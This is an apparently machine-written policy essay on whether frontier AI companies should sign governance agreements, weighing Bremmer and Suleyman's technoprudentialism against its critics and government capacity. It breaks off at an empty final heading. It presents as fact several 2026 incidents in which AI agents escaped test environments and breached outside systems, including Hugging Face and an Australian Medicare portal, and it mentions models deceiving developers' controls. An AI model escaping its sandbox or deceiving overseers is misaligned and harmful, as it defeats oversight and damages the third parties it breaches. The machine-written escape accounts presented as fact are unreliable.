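# AI Companies as Signatories: Whether New Institutions Can Govern Frontier AI When Firms Outpace Governments

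## How a company can be bound by AI rules

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models. Governments in Europe and the United States try to govern these companies by passing laws, collecting public pledges and helping to draft codes that a company may choose to sign. Some writers on AI policy argue that governments can no longer do this alone, because the companies move faster and know more about their products than officials do. On this view, companies should sign AI agreements in their own name and sit in the bodies that make the rules. Opponents fear that firms would use such a seat to write weak rules for themselves. Much of the disagreement depends on what a signature commits a company to, which ranges from almost nothing to a duty enforceable in court.

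### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

General-purpose models have many unrelated uses, such as writing software and summarising contracts, and "most capable" is too loose a phrase for a statute. Legislators have therefore turned to the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can count. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as published by the New York State Senate, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training, often on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, has the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's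 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A company can estimate how much computation a model will use before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. New York's Act therefore covers a developer that has only begun training but intends to cross the computation threshold. This legal definition doesn't fully match the everyday meaning of "frontier model". A model above the threshold remains a frontier model in New York law after better models replace it, and the Act would not cover a developer that reached the same ability with computation below the threshold.

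New York also applies a size test, placing its heavier duties only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, among the firms that must register. A House draft of June 2026 would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook, also belongs on most such lists. All five are American companies or belong to one. President Donald Trump has warned that excessive regulation at home would benefit China, which is also developing the technology, according to Spangler's *NYS' new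 AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

### What makes a company a signatory

A signatory is a company that formally signs an agreement, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. The word comes from diplomacy, where states sign treaties. By signing, a company agrees to a specific text, which outsiders can then compare with its conduct.

A company that officials only consult gives its opinion but makes no commitment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed Connecticut's AI bill SB 5 at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor in May to veto it. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast. The industry had no power to stop the bill, and it took on no obligation by speaking against it.

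Other companies are bound by rules they did not agree to. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, which began only after the government had acted. Ordinary statutes also bind companies without their consent. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, and The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that companies headquartered elsewhere are not automatically exempt.

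A company votes on the rules when it has a seat in the body that adopts them and its vote counts towards the result. This is separate from signing, since a company can sign rules it did not help write. A voting member may also have to follow rules it voted against.

Each of these describes how a company relates to a single rule, so the same company can fit several at once. Besides the export restriction, Anthropic has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as has OpenAI, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic has also privately shared a draft federal bill with lawmakers. Sharing a draft can shape a rule more than signing it or voting on it.

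### Five forms of signature

The forms below run roughly from the least legal force to the most.

A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own. Companies and officials agree on the wording, and the company usually checks its own conduct or chooses who will. A company that breaks the promise risks its reputation and the government's goodwill, but it can be taken to court only if its conduct also violates another law, such as a ban on deceptive business practices. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, counts the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 among the voluntary measures that the current administration prefers.

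A **code of practice tied to a law** contains detailed rules, drafted with industry, that a company may sign to show that it complies with that law. The public regulator responsible for the law checks compliance with the code. A signatory that breaks the code can no longer use it to show compliance and can still be penalized under the law. The EU code works this way, and a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from the state's SB 315, would give a signature legal effect outside the EU. A developer that had written a suitable safety protocol would count as compliant in Illinois if it agreed "to be bound by" the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Instead of agreeing to the EU requirements, the developer could agree to give a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

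A company that joins a **self-regulatory organisation** comes under a private body funded by its industry and supervised by a public agency. The body writes detailed rules, inspects its members and can discipline those that break the rules. If the law requires membership to do business, expulsion can close a company. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Ramzanali and Lenhart stress that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as industry standards.

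Under a **duty to contract with a licensed evaluator**, a company must by law hire a state-approved outside organisation to test its models or check its safety controls. A company that doesn't hire one can face a public penalty, while the consequences of a bad result depend on the statute. Illinois imposes the duty to hire. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must retain an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. California will soon begin the licensing part, in which the state designates and oversees independent verifiers.

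**Membership of an international body** would give a company a formal place beside governments. States write the founding treaty or charter, the body's staff or members monitor compliance, and a member that breaks the rules can lose its seat or face another penalty set by the treaty. Membership's place at the strong end of the scale depends on the body's powers. It would bind a company more strongly than any other signature described here if states agreed to enforce the body's decisions in their own courts, but no more strongly than a pledge if the body could only make recommendations.

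The more legal force a rule has, the less freedom a company tends to have to refuse it. A company can decline a voluntary pledge without legal consequences. It can also decline the EU code, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. A developer covered by the Illinois law can choose its auditor, but the law requires it to have one, so its signature on the audit contract is poor evidence that it agrees with the rule.

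### The law that applies without a signature

In December 2026, binding law on frontier AI comes from the European Union and a few American states. The EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). An amending law of July 2026 postponed only the separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, and its fines for model providers can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates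 increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin only on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The United States still had no comprehensive federal statute on 2 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

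New York's statute makes the safety framework from the voluntary pledge a legal requirement. The legislators found that the major developers already published such frameworks by choice, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. The Act therefore requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework. Each framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer decides most of what to promise on each topic. If it violates its framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

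This gives legal force to a company's own commitments without any agreement between company and state, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, so that they have less to breach. A developer can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The penalties are small relative to revenue. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a first violation is about 0.2% of that amount, and the share falls as revenue grows.

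The American rules may change in 2027. As introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the New York and Illinois laws. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. Her outline of 19 November would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one, though she has not released the full text. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband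 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. New York has meanwhile opened its registration portal, and on 17 November its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

### What regulators know and what they can do

Information asymmetry is a recurring concept in arguments for bringing companies into rule-making. It means that the regulated firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. This arises easily in frontier AI because the company trains the model, runs most of the tests, keeps the logs and can use the model internally before anyone outside has seen it.

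An episode from July 2026 shows the problem. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission later judged the companies' voluntary information insufficient and demanded more from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official said it does once the model escapes and affects the EU market.

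A duty to report incidents narrows the asymmetry only for events that meet its definition of an incident. Under New York's RAISE Act, if a breakout injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had used deceptive techniques against the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A similar breach could therefore fall outside the Act's 72-hour reporting rule.

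State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It depends on staff, skill, money, access and legal powers, and a government can have some of these without the others. New York's RAISE Act gives the state's new AI oversight office legal powers and provides money by charging large developers a share of its costs, but the office was slower to hire staff. Spangler reported that Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, a deputy director, on 21 September 2026, little more than three months before enforcement was due to begin.

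An institution can have the skill and equipment to test AI models and still lack information that the companies hold. New York has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced models, with contributions from more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what AI companies disclose publicly. To test unreleased models, it would need companies to agree to give it access or a legislature to require them to do so.

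## The case for making AI companies signatories

In August 2023, the political analyst Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman made an unusually direct case for company signatures in *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They wrote that technology companies should be "parties to international summits and signatories to any agreements on AI". At the time, none of the laws that now bind frontier developers was in force.

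Suleyman was arguing for a seat that his own company might have filled. The byline of *The AI Power Paradox* names him as chief executive and co-founder of Inflection AI, and the text says Inflection was one of seven developers that had made voluntary safety pledges the month before. His stake is a reason to check each step of the argument, though it doesn't make any step false. Some of the essay's demands would also have constrained Inflection, such as placing the burden of proving safety on developers and giving regulators direct access to important models.

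### The argument, premise by premise

Bremmer and Suleyman do not number their steps, but the argument can be set out in this order:

1. AI changes faster than governments can make rules for it.
2. Outside China, a handful of companies control the most advanced AI, and they alone understand most of what it can do.
3. AI crosses borders and is easy to copy, so one gap in the rules can defeat the whole system.
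4. Rules that exclude those who hold the power will fail.
5. Therefore AI companies should take part in summits and sign the agreements that result.

"The AI Power Paradox" argues that AI is advancing faster than governments can regulate it. When it was published, the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, while the EU had needed a decade or more to regulate earlier digital technologies such as social media. The "paradox" is that AI's progress makes governing it harder over time, so a government that falls behind may never catch up.

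The claim about control covers what models can do, who can use them, how and where. Bremmer and Suleyman exempt China, where the state has absorbed technology companies into its own structure. They also allow that today's leading companies may lose their advantage to many smaller developers as open-source models, which anyone can download and run, become cheaper. This possibility weakens the case for making companies signatories, because an agreement with the current leaders binds only those leaders, and Bremmer and Suleyman are unsure that power will stay with them.

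The third premise depends on a contrast with climate change. Every country that cuts its emissions helps somewhat, whatever the others do, so success depends on the sum of all efforts. The authors argue that AI safety depends on the least careful participant, because one dangerous model released anywhere could do damage everywhere. They cite Meta's Llama-1, a powerful model that leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in March 2023.

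To support the fourth premise, Bremmer and Suleyman say that governments gave earlier technology companies so much freedom that the companies overstepped, and that officials then reacted harshly, which helped neither the industry nor the public. They argue that if developers took part in rule-making from the start, a more collaborative culture would develop and governments would have less need for costly and adversarial regulation later.

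### Technoprudentialism and its three institutions

The authors call their approach "technoprudentialism", after macroprudential financial regulation, which is meant to identify risks to the whole financial system. In a summary for GZERO Media, the outlet he founded, Bremmer argued that the world should govern AI much as it governs global finance, by finding and reducing risks to global stability before they cause harm, without stifling innovation.

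Five principles guide the design. Governance should be *precautionary*, preventing serious harm in advance and requiring developers to show that a system is safe above some reasonable threshold. It should be *agile*, so that rules change as the technology does. It should be *inclusive*, giving scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society a place alongside companies. It should be *impermeable*, covering every country and the whole supply chain, from chip factories to users, and making joining easy and leaving difficult. Finally, it should be *targeted*, matching the tool to the risk, with limits on chip sales for one danger, voluntary guidance for another, and strict enforcement where a failure would be grave.

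Bremmer and Suleyman would build at least three institutions on these principles. The first is a scientific panel that would regularly assess AI's capabilities and risks. It would be modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The panel would advise but not make rules, and to be credible it would need to be independent of rivalries between governments and of scientific fashion.

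A second regime would resemble arms control between the United States and China. A third party would propose limits and police them. It would use verification methods from weapons treaties to check things inspectors can count, such as advanced chips and data centres. The authors thought Washington and Beijing might cooperate first on stopping the spread of systems that threaten both governments. Political conditions have not improved since. Bremmer told GZERO Media at the time of the 2026 Munich Security Conference that there was "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI.

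The third institution is the Geotechnology Stability Board, which would respond when AI caused a dangerous disruption. It takes its name and much of its design from the Financial Stability Board, which assesses weaknesses in the world financial system and coordinates action among national authorities. The new board would pool expertise, work through national regulators and deal directly with the largest AI companies. It would also take charge of open-source AI. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board would have the power to take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

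The financial comparison supports company signatures less than it first appears to. Bremmer and Suleyman describe the Financial Stability Board as a body of central bankers, finance ministries and supervisory authorities. Large banks matter to its work, and regulators watch them closely, but Bremmer and Suleyman do not list the banks as members. They say their new board would "engage directly with the private sector", which a board of public officials could do through meetings and inspections. They never specify what legal effect a company's signature would have in any of the three institutions.

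### What the authors concede

Bremmer and Suleyman limit the proposal, arguing that states should "always retain final veto power over policy decisions" and that some subjects are best left to governments alone. They would not give companies the same rights and privileges as states, because other countries recognise a state as acting on behalf of its citizens, while a company's power over AI does not come from an election or social contract. They also warn governments to guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. They welcome promises like the July 2023 pledges, which Suleyman's company had joined, but call them "no substitute for legally binding national and international regulation".

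These limits rule out the most alarming reading of the essay, in which companies would have equal standing with states and could block a treaty. They also make it harder to explain why companies should sign. A state's signature matters because the state can normally refuse an agreement and stay outside it. If governments can overrule companies on every policy decision, the rules can take effect without the companies' approval, and their signatures must serve some other purpose. They could record a promise to share information or make later refusal embarrassing.

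### From the technopolar moment to the technopolar paradox

The premise that companies hold the power is older than the 2023 essay. Bremmer introduced the idea of a "technopolar" order in a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Technopolar Moment". *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, his summary for a general audience, argues that a handful of technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space and compete with states for geopolitical influence. His leading example was how companies responded to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter decided on their own to remove President Trump from their platforms, as did Amazon, Apple and Google when they banned Parler, a social network that rioters had used.

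Bremmer sorted the companies by what their leaders wanted. Globalist companies wanted states to leave them alone so that they could sell everywhere. Nationalist companies served the interests of their home governments. The founders of techno-utopian companies hoped to hasten the end of the nation-state and take over its responsibilities. He also admitted that states still have considerable power over companies. National law creates corporations, and their servers, staff and money sit on territory that some government controls. He thought it was a separate question whether governments were able and willing to use that power.

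Four years later, Bremmer (2025) revised his view in *The Technopolar Paradox*. In 2021 he had sketched three possible futures: a global digital order run by companies, a technology cold war run by states, and a world in which technology firms replaced states as the dominant power. He now judged that none had quite arrived. China's government had taken total control of its technology sector. In the United States, several of the men he had called techno-utopians had stopped trying to escape the state and begun trying to capture it. His main evidence was Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help elect Donald Trump and a Republican Congress, then led a government efficiency office while keeping his companies. Bremmer noted that the alliance might not last, but he expected the damage to government capacity to outlast it.

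He still argued that AI's pace would quickly make any rules obsolete and that a few firms alone understood most of what their models could do. The main change was the danger he feared. In 2021 he saw companies rivalling states, but by 2025 he wrote in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that the issue was whether open societies could survive a fusion of the two.

That revision weakens a safeguard in the 2023 proposal. A state veto protects the public only if the government is independent of the companies. If company owners help to direct the government, the same people can influence both the signature and the veto. China has the opposite problem, because the ruling party can already command its companies and so gains little from their consent. Bremmer still supports shared oversight. "It can't just be the tech companies. It can't just be the US government," he argued in GZERO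 Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026). A month later, GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026) reported his view that companies were unwilling to regulate themselves and that political leaders lacked expertise.

### Critics of the technopolar thesis

Some scholars of international relations reject the premise that companies rival states. Stephen Walt of Harvard did so in a 2021 reply to Bremmer, excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). He argued that corporations have limited liability and legal personhood because governments granted them, and that the Chinese company Huawei could no longer buy the chips it needed because a government blocked the sales. States also control the legitimate use of force.

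Daniel Drezner of Tufts University disputed Bremmer's thesis in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, using examples from 2022. The United States restricted chip sales to China even though this hurt Apple and Intel. Musk, then the clearest example of a techno-utopian, needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and had publicly supported the EU law that would regulate it. Drezner concluded that Musk was trying not to anger any government he could not safely ignore. He accepted that technology companies have some independent effect on world politics, but he compared Bremmer's thesis to claims made about multinational corporations half a century earlier, which decades of research later showed were exaggerated.

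Much of this dispute is about whether states use the power they have over companies. Bremmer granted in 2021 that states have such power, and Drezner's examples show governments using it against some of the largest companies in the world. But his examples come mostly from the United States, China and the EU. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warns that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A country with no AI industry and a small market has much less to threaten them with in return.

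Other researchers think a contest between states and firms is the wrong model. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways in which the two strengthen and weaken each other. States subsidise AI companies and fund research that benefits them, and companies supply states with surveillance and military tools. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) also expect public and private power to cooperate and compete at once, without companies replacing states.

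The export controls that the US government placed on Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 tested the premise on an AI company. The order came three days after the models' release and covered every foreign national, including the company's own noncitizen employees, according to Fried's Hudson Institute report, *Who Governs the Machine?* Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company publicly disputed the order's technical grounds but obeyed it. Anthropic knew more about its models than the officials did and ran the systems that delivered them, yet a government could still make it withdraw them within days of release. The second premise of the 2023 essay is therefore plausible if it means that companies know more about their models than governments do and run them day to day, but much weaker if it means that companies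 have final authority over them, at least between an American company and Washington.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if companies do hold most of the power over AI, the fourth premise, that rules which exclude them will fail, is ambiguous. A rule can exclude companies by not applying to them, or by applying to them without giving them a part in drafting it. Rules that didn't bind the main developers would plainly achieve little, but an ordinary statute can bind companies without their signature. To conclude that companies should be signatories, Bremmer and Suleyman also need to claim that rules fail when companies have not agreed to them or helped to write them. They combine the two ideas when they describe companies as "involved in—and bound by—the rule-making processes", but that phrase doesn't establish that one requires the other.

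Their history of technology regulation has a similar weakness. If governments regretted giving earlier companies too much freedom, perhaps they should have imposed firm rules sooner. The history doesn't show that the companies overstepped because officials had excluded them from negotiations.

Another objection is that companies lack the legitimacy to govern. Fried reports that Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI called for "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". She argues on secular grounds that deciding what counts as a weapon, or when a human is meaningfully in control of one, takes legal and political judgment, and that democracies traditionally leave such decisions to legislatures, courts and military authorities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* likewise treats the democratic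 process as the sole arbiter of how the state uses force. Bremmer and Suleyman accept much of this objection when they reserve the final veto for states, but they argue for including companies on the practical ground that governance won't work without them.

The third premise weakens the conclusion even on practical grounds. If one gap can defeat the whole system, a single developer that declines to sign can defeat it, and an arrangement that depends on consent cannot prevent that. The proposal is meant to address this problem by making joining easy enough "to compel participation" and putting companies that leave at a disadvantage. But the system then depends on pressure to join, and only governments, or a body with their backing, can apply enough pressure to a company that would rather stay out.

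### The reply from cooperation

A defender of signatures can answer that cooperation produces information and compliance that coercion cannot. An official can order a company to hand over its test results, but has to know which tests matter and whether the results are complete. A company that wants a rule to work can volunteer a warning that nobody thought to ask for, or tell drafters early that a proposed test measures the wrong thing. Bremmer and Suleyman suggest this reply when they say that governments neither understand nor control AI and that early participation would make regulation less adversarial. Srivastava and Bullock argue more generally that states that govern through privately owned AI infrastructure depend on companies to help develop the capacity to regulate it.

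Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon offers some support. In 2025 the Pentagon accepted the company's restrictions on using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Early in 2026, by Fried's account, it asked to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label never before applied to an American company. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) took this as a sign of how far the administration would go to make technology companies comply. Courts have since issued conflicting rulings on the label. The government could punish Anthropic, but in Fried's account it had not obtained the unrestricted use it wanted. Coercion seems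 better at stopping a company from doing something than at getting its willing cooperation, though this was a contract dispute with a customer and may not predict how a company would treat a safety rule.

The June order points to a mixture of cooperation and compulsion. According to Fried, the government lifted it after Anthropic agreed to strengthen safeguards and give officials access to future models before release. Such access would give officials the information that defenders of cooperation hope to gain. But the agreement followed a shutdown, so it is poor evidence that a company would grant the same access to a government that couldn't compel it.

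The reply also supports some roles for companies better than others. If officials lack knowledge, they have good reason to consult companies while drafting rules and to sign agreements with them on testing and access. Giving companies a vote on the final text requires a stronger argument: that they would share less information or comply less without one. Bremmer and Suleyman cite the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with researchers and charities, as a good example of a mixed forum, but they give no example of an industry that complied better with its rules because it had helped write them.

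A company's consent matters most to countries that cannot compel it. The levers that Singh and Reuel list for states, such as antitrust cases, chip controls and access to the electricity grid, work mainly on companies with staff, sales or data centres within reach. A small country may have none of these levers to use against an American developer, and a signed commitment from the company may be the most it can get. Even a signed commitment would have limits. When Anthropic switched off its models in June under an order from Washington, a French government advisory council called the event "the materialization of the kill switch". A signed promise to keep French users connected would not have released Anthropic from that order.

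## Whether AI firms really outpace governments

The claim that AI companies outpace governments can mean four things: companies release models faster than legislatures write rules, know more about those models than officials do, have more staff and money, or operate outside the government's legal powers. A government can be behind on one and ahead on another, and the remedies differ. Officials who lack knowledge need access to models and records, while those who lack legal authority need a statute or, failing that, the company's consent.

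### Speed

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the American law professor Gary Marchant described what scholars now call the pacing problem. He saw two causes: legislators write laws as if technology would stay the same, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that should update those laws have become slower. Bremmer and Suleyman's first premise is a version of this argument.

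Acting early has its own difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge called the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer easily reversible choices, since they were bound to get some wrong. On his account, a faster legislature would not be enough, because it might act before it knew what harm to prevent.

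The EU's AI Act fits both descriptions. The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and negotiators added a chapter on such models before they reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

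AI capability grew quickly over the same years. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. The horizon therefore grew at least 274-fold in three years, which is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months. A rougher estimate covers the 1,929 days from the Commission's proposal to its power to fine. METR's average doubling time since 2019 is about 196 days, which gives nearly ten doublings over that period, or growth of roughly 900-fold.

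These multiples don't mean that AI became 900 times more useful or more dangerous. METR relies heavily on software tasks and considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Laws also don't become outdated at the rate that capability grows. A duty to report serious incidents still makes sense when models improve, but a fixed computation threshold may not. The chapter missing from the 2021 proposal is better evidence of a speed gap than any growth rate, because the products the EU most wanted to regulate by 2023 had hardly reached the public when drafting began.

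Other lawmakers and officials have moved much faster. California enacted SB 53 within nine months of its introduction in 2025, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models three days after their release. Comprehensive legislation takes longer, especially in the EU, where the Parliament and a large majority of member governments must agree, and in Congress, which has not passed a general AI statute.

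The June restriction also weakens the second half of Collingridge's dilemma for models that a company runs on its own servers. Anthropic said the recalled product was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", yet it could switch the product off on the day the order arrived. The dilemma still applies in full to models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Knowledge

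In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) reached systems outside the companies running them. The order in which people found out about these incidents gives some measure of the knowledge gap.

OpenAI learned in August that its agents had gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event and at least ten days after learning of it.

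For much of that time OpenAI did not know either. The same was true of the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

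These delays have two causes. A company may be slow to tell the government what it has found, which a reporting deadline can address. It may also be slow to notice what its own agents have done, and a deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident doesn't shorten that delay. To detect incidents earlier, a regulator would have to require better monitoring or obtain the records and examine them itself. METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face agents on 26 August, which suggests that outsiders can understand such an event once they can see the evidence.

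Companies are also uncertain about what their models can do. When OpenAI announced a model with strong hacking abilities in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it conceded that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used" and gave that uncertainty as one reason for releasing the model in stages. Segal warns that a sudden advance could find governments unprepared.

Governments have some knowledge that companies lack. Intelligence agencies know more about how foreign militaries and spies attack computer systems, and they can test a model against classified information. An American executive order of June 2026 has officials run classified tests and share the results with developers "as appropriate".

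### Staff and money

Several governments have created specialist bodies to narrow the knowledge gap. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, tests advanced models and publishes research on their risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work inside the US Commerce Department. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish its own institute, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation.

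The bodies differ greatly in size. The British institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and by 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress allotted CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. When the Commission launched the AI Office that year, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technical specialists.

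Pay makes hiring difficult even where the budget is generous. In 2025, the British institute advertised technical jobs with salaries of about £65,000 to £145,000. The *Wall Street Journal* reported late that year that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A public institute cannot match that pay, though it can offer unusual access and a sense of public service.

National spending shows a similar imbalance. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government invested in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, about 33 times as much. The comparison overstates the regulator's problem, since private investment pays for data centres and products that no inspector needs to reproduce. Similarly, a tax authority can audit companies without matching their revenue, as long as it has enough auditors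 and a right to see the accounts.

The British record shows how much a well-funded institute can do. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of the abilities of more than 30 advanced models since November 2023, in areas such as chemistry, biology and hacking. The institute also found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined, although this took longer on some newer models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the institute and other organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

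But the institute has no legal power to demand an unreleased model. It tests what companies agree to show it, on terms it must negotiate. If a company refused, the institute could test the model after its public release, but with the safeguards in place and without the company's internal records.

American officials have relied on companies for staff and computing power as well as access. When CAISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical experts who remained in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to place its own staff alongside government evaluators and to give the government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. This help makes better tests possible, but it also makes the government's ability to test partly dependent on the company being tested. Legislators could reduce that dependence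 by spending more, so the resource gap is at least partly a choice.

### Legal authority and the order of 2 June

Washington's interventions in the summer of 2026 are the best test of whether a government can control a frontier model without a law written for AI. They began with a voluntary scheme. In May, President Trump had dropped an earlier draft order that Lawfare described as about as mild as a serious government response could be. One source it quoted explained that Trump "just hates regulation".

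On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The threshold therefore depends on a model's cyber capabilities, unlike the computation thresholds in state law.

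The order also required agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model in development met the threshold. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The government could therefore see a model well before the public does.

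Section 3(c) of the order bars officials from reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The limit applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also gives companies no right they could enforce in court. The Commerce Department therefore remained free to require a licence under export control law, and it did so ten days after the order.

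### The order against Anthropic

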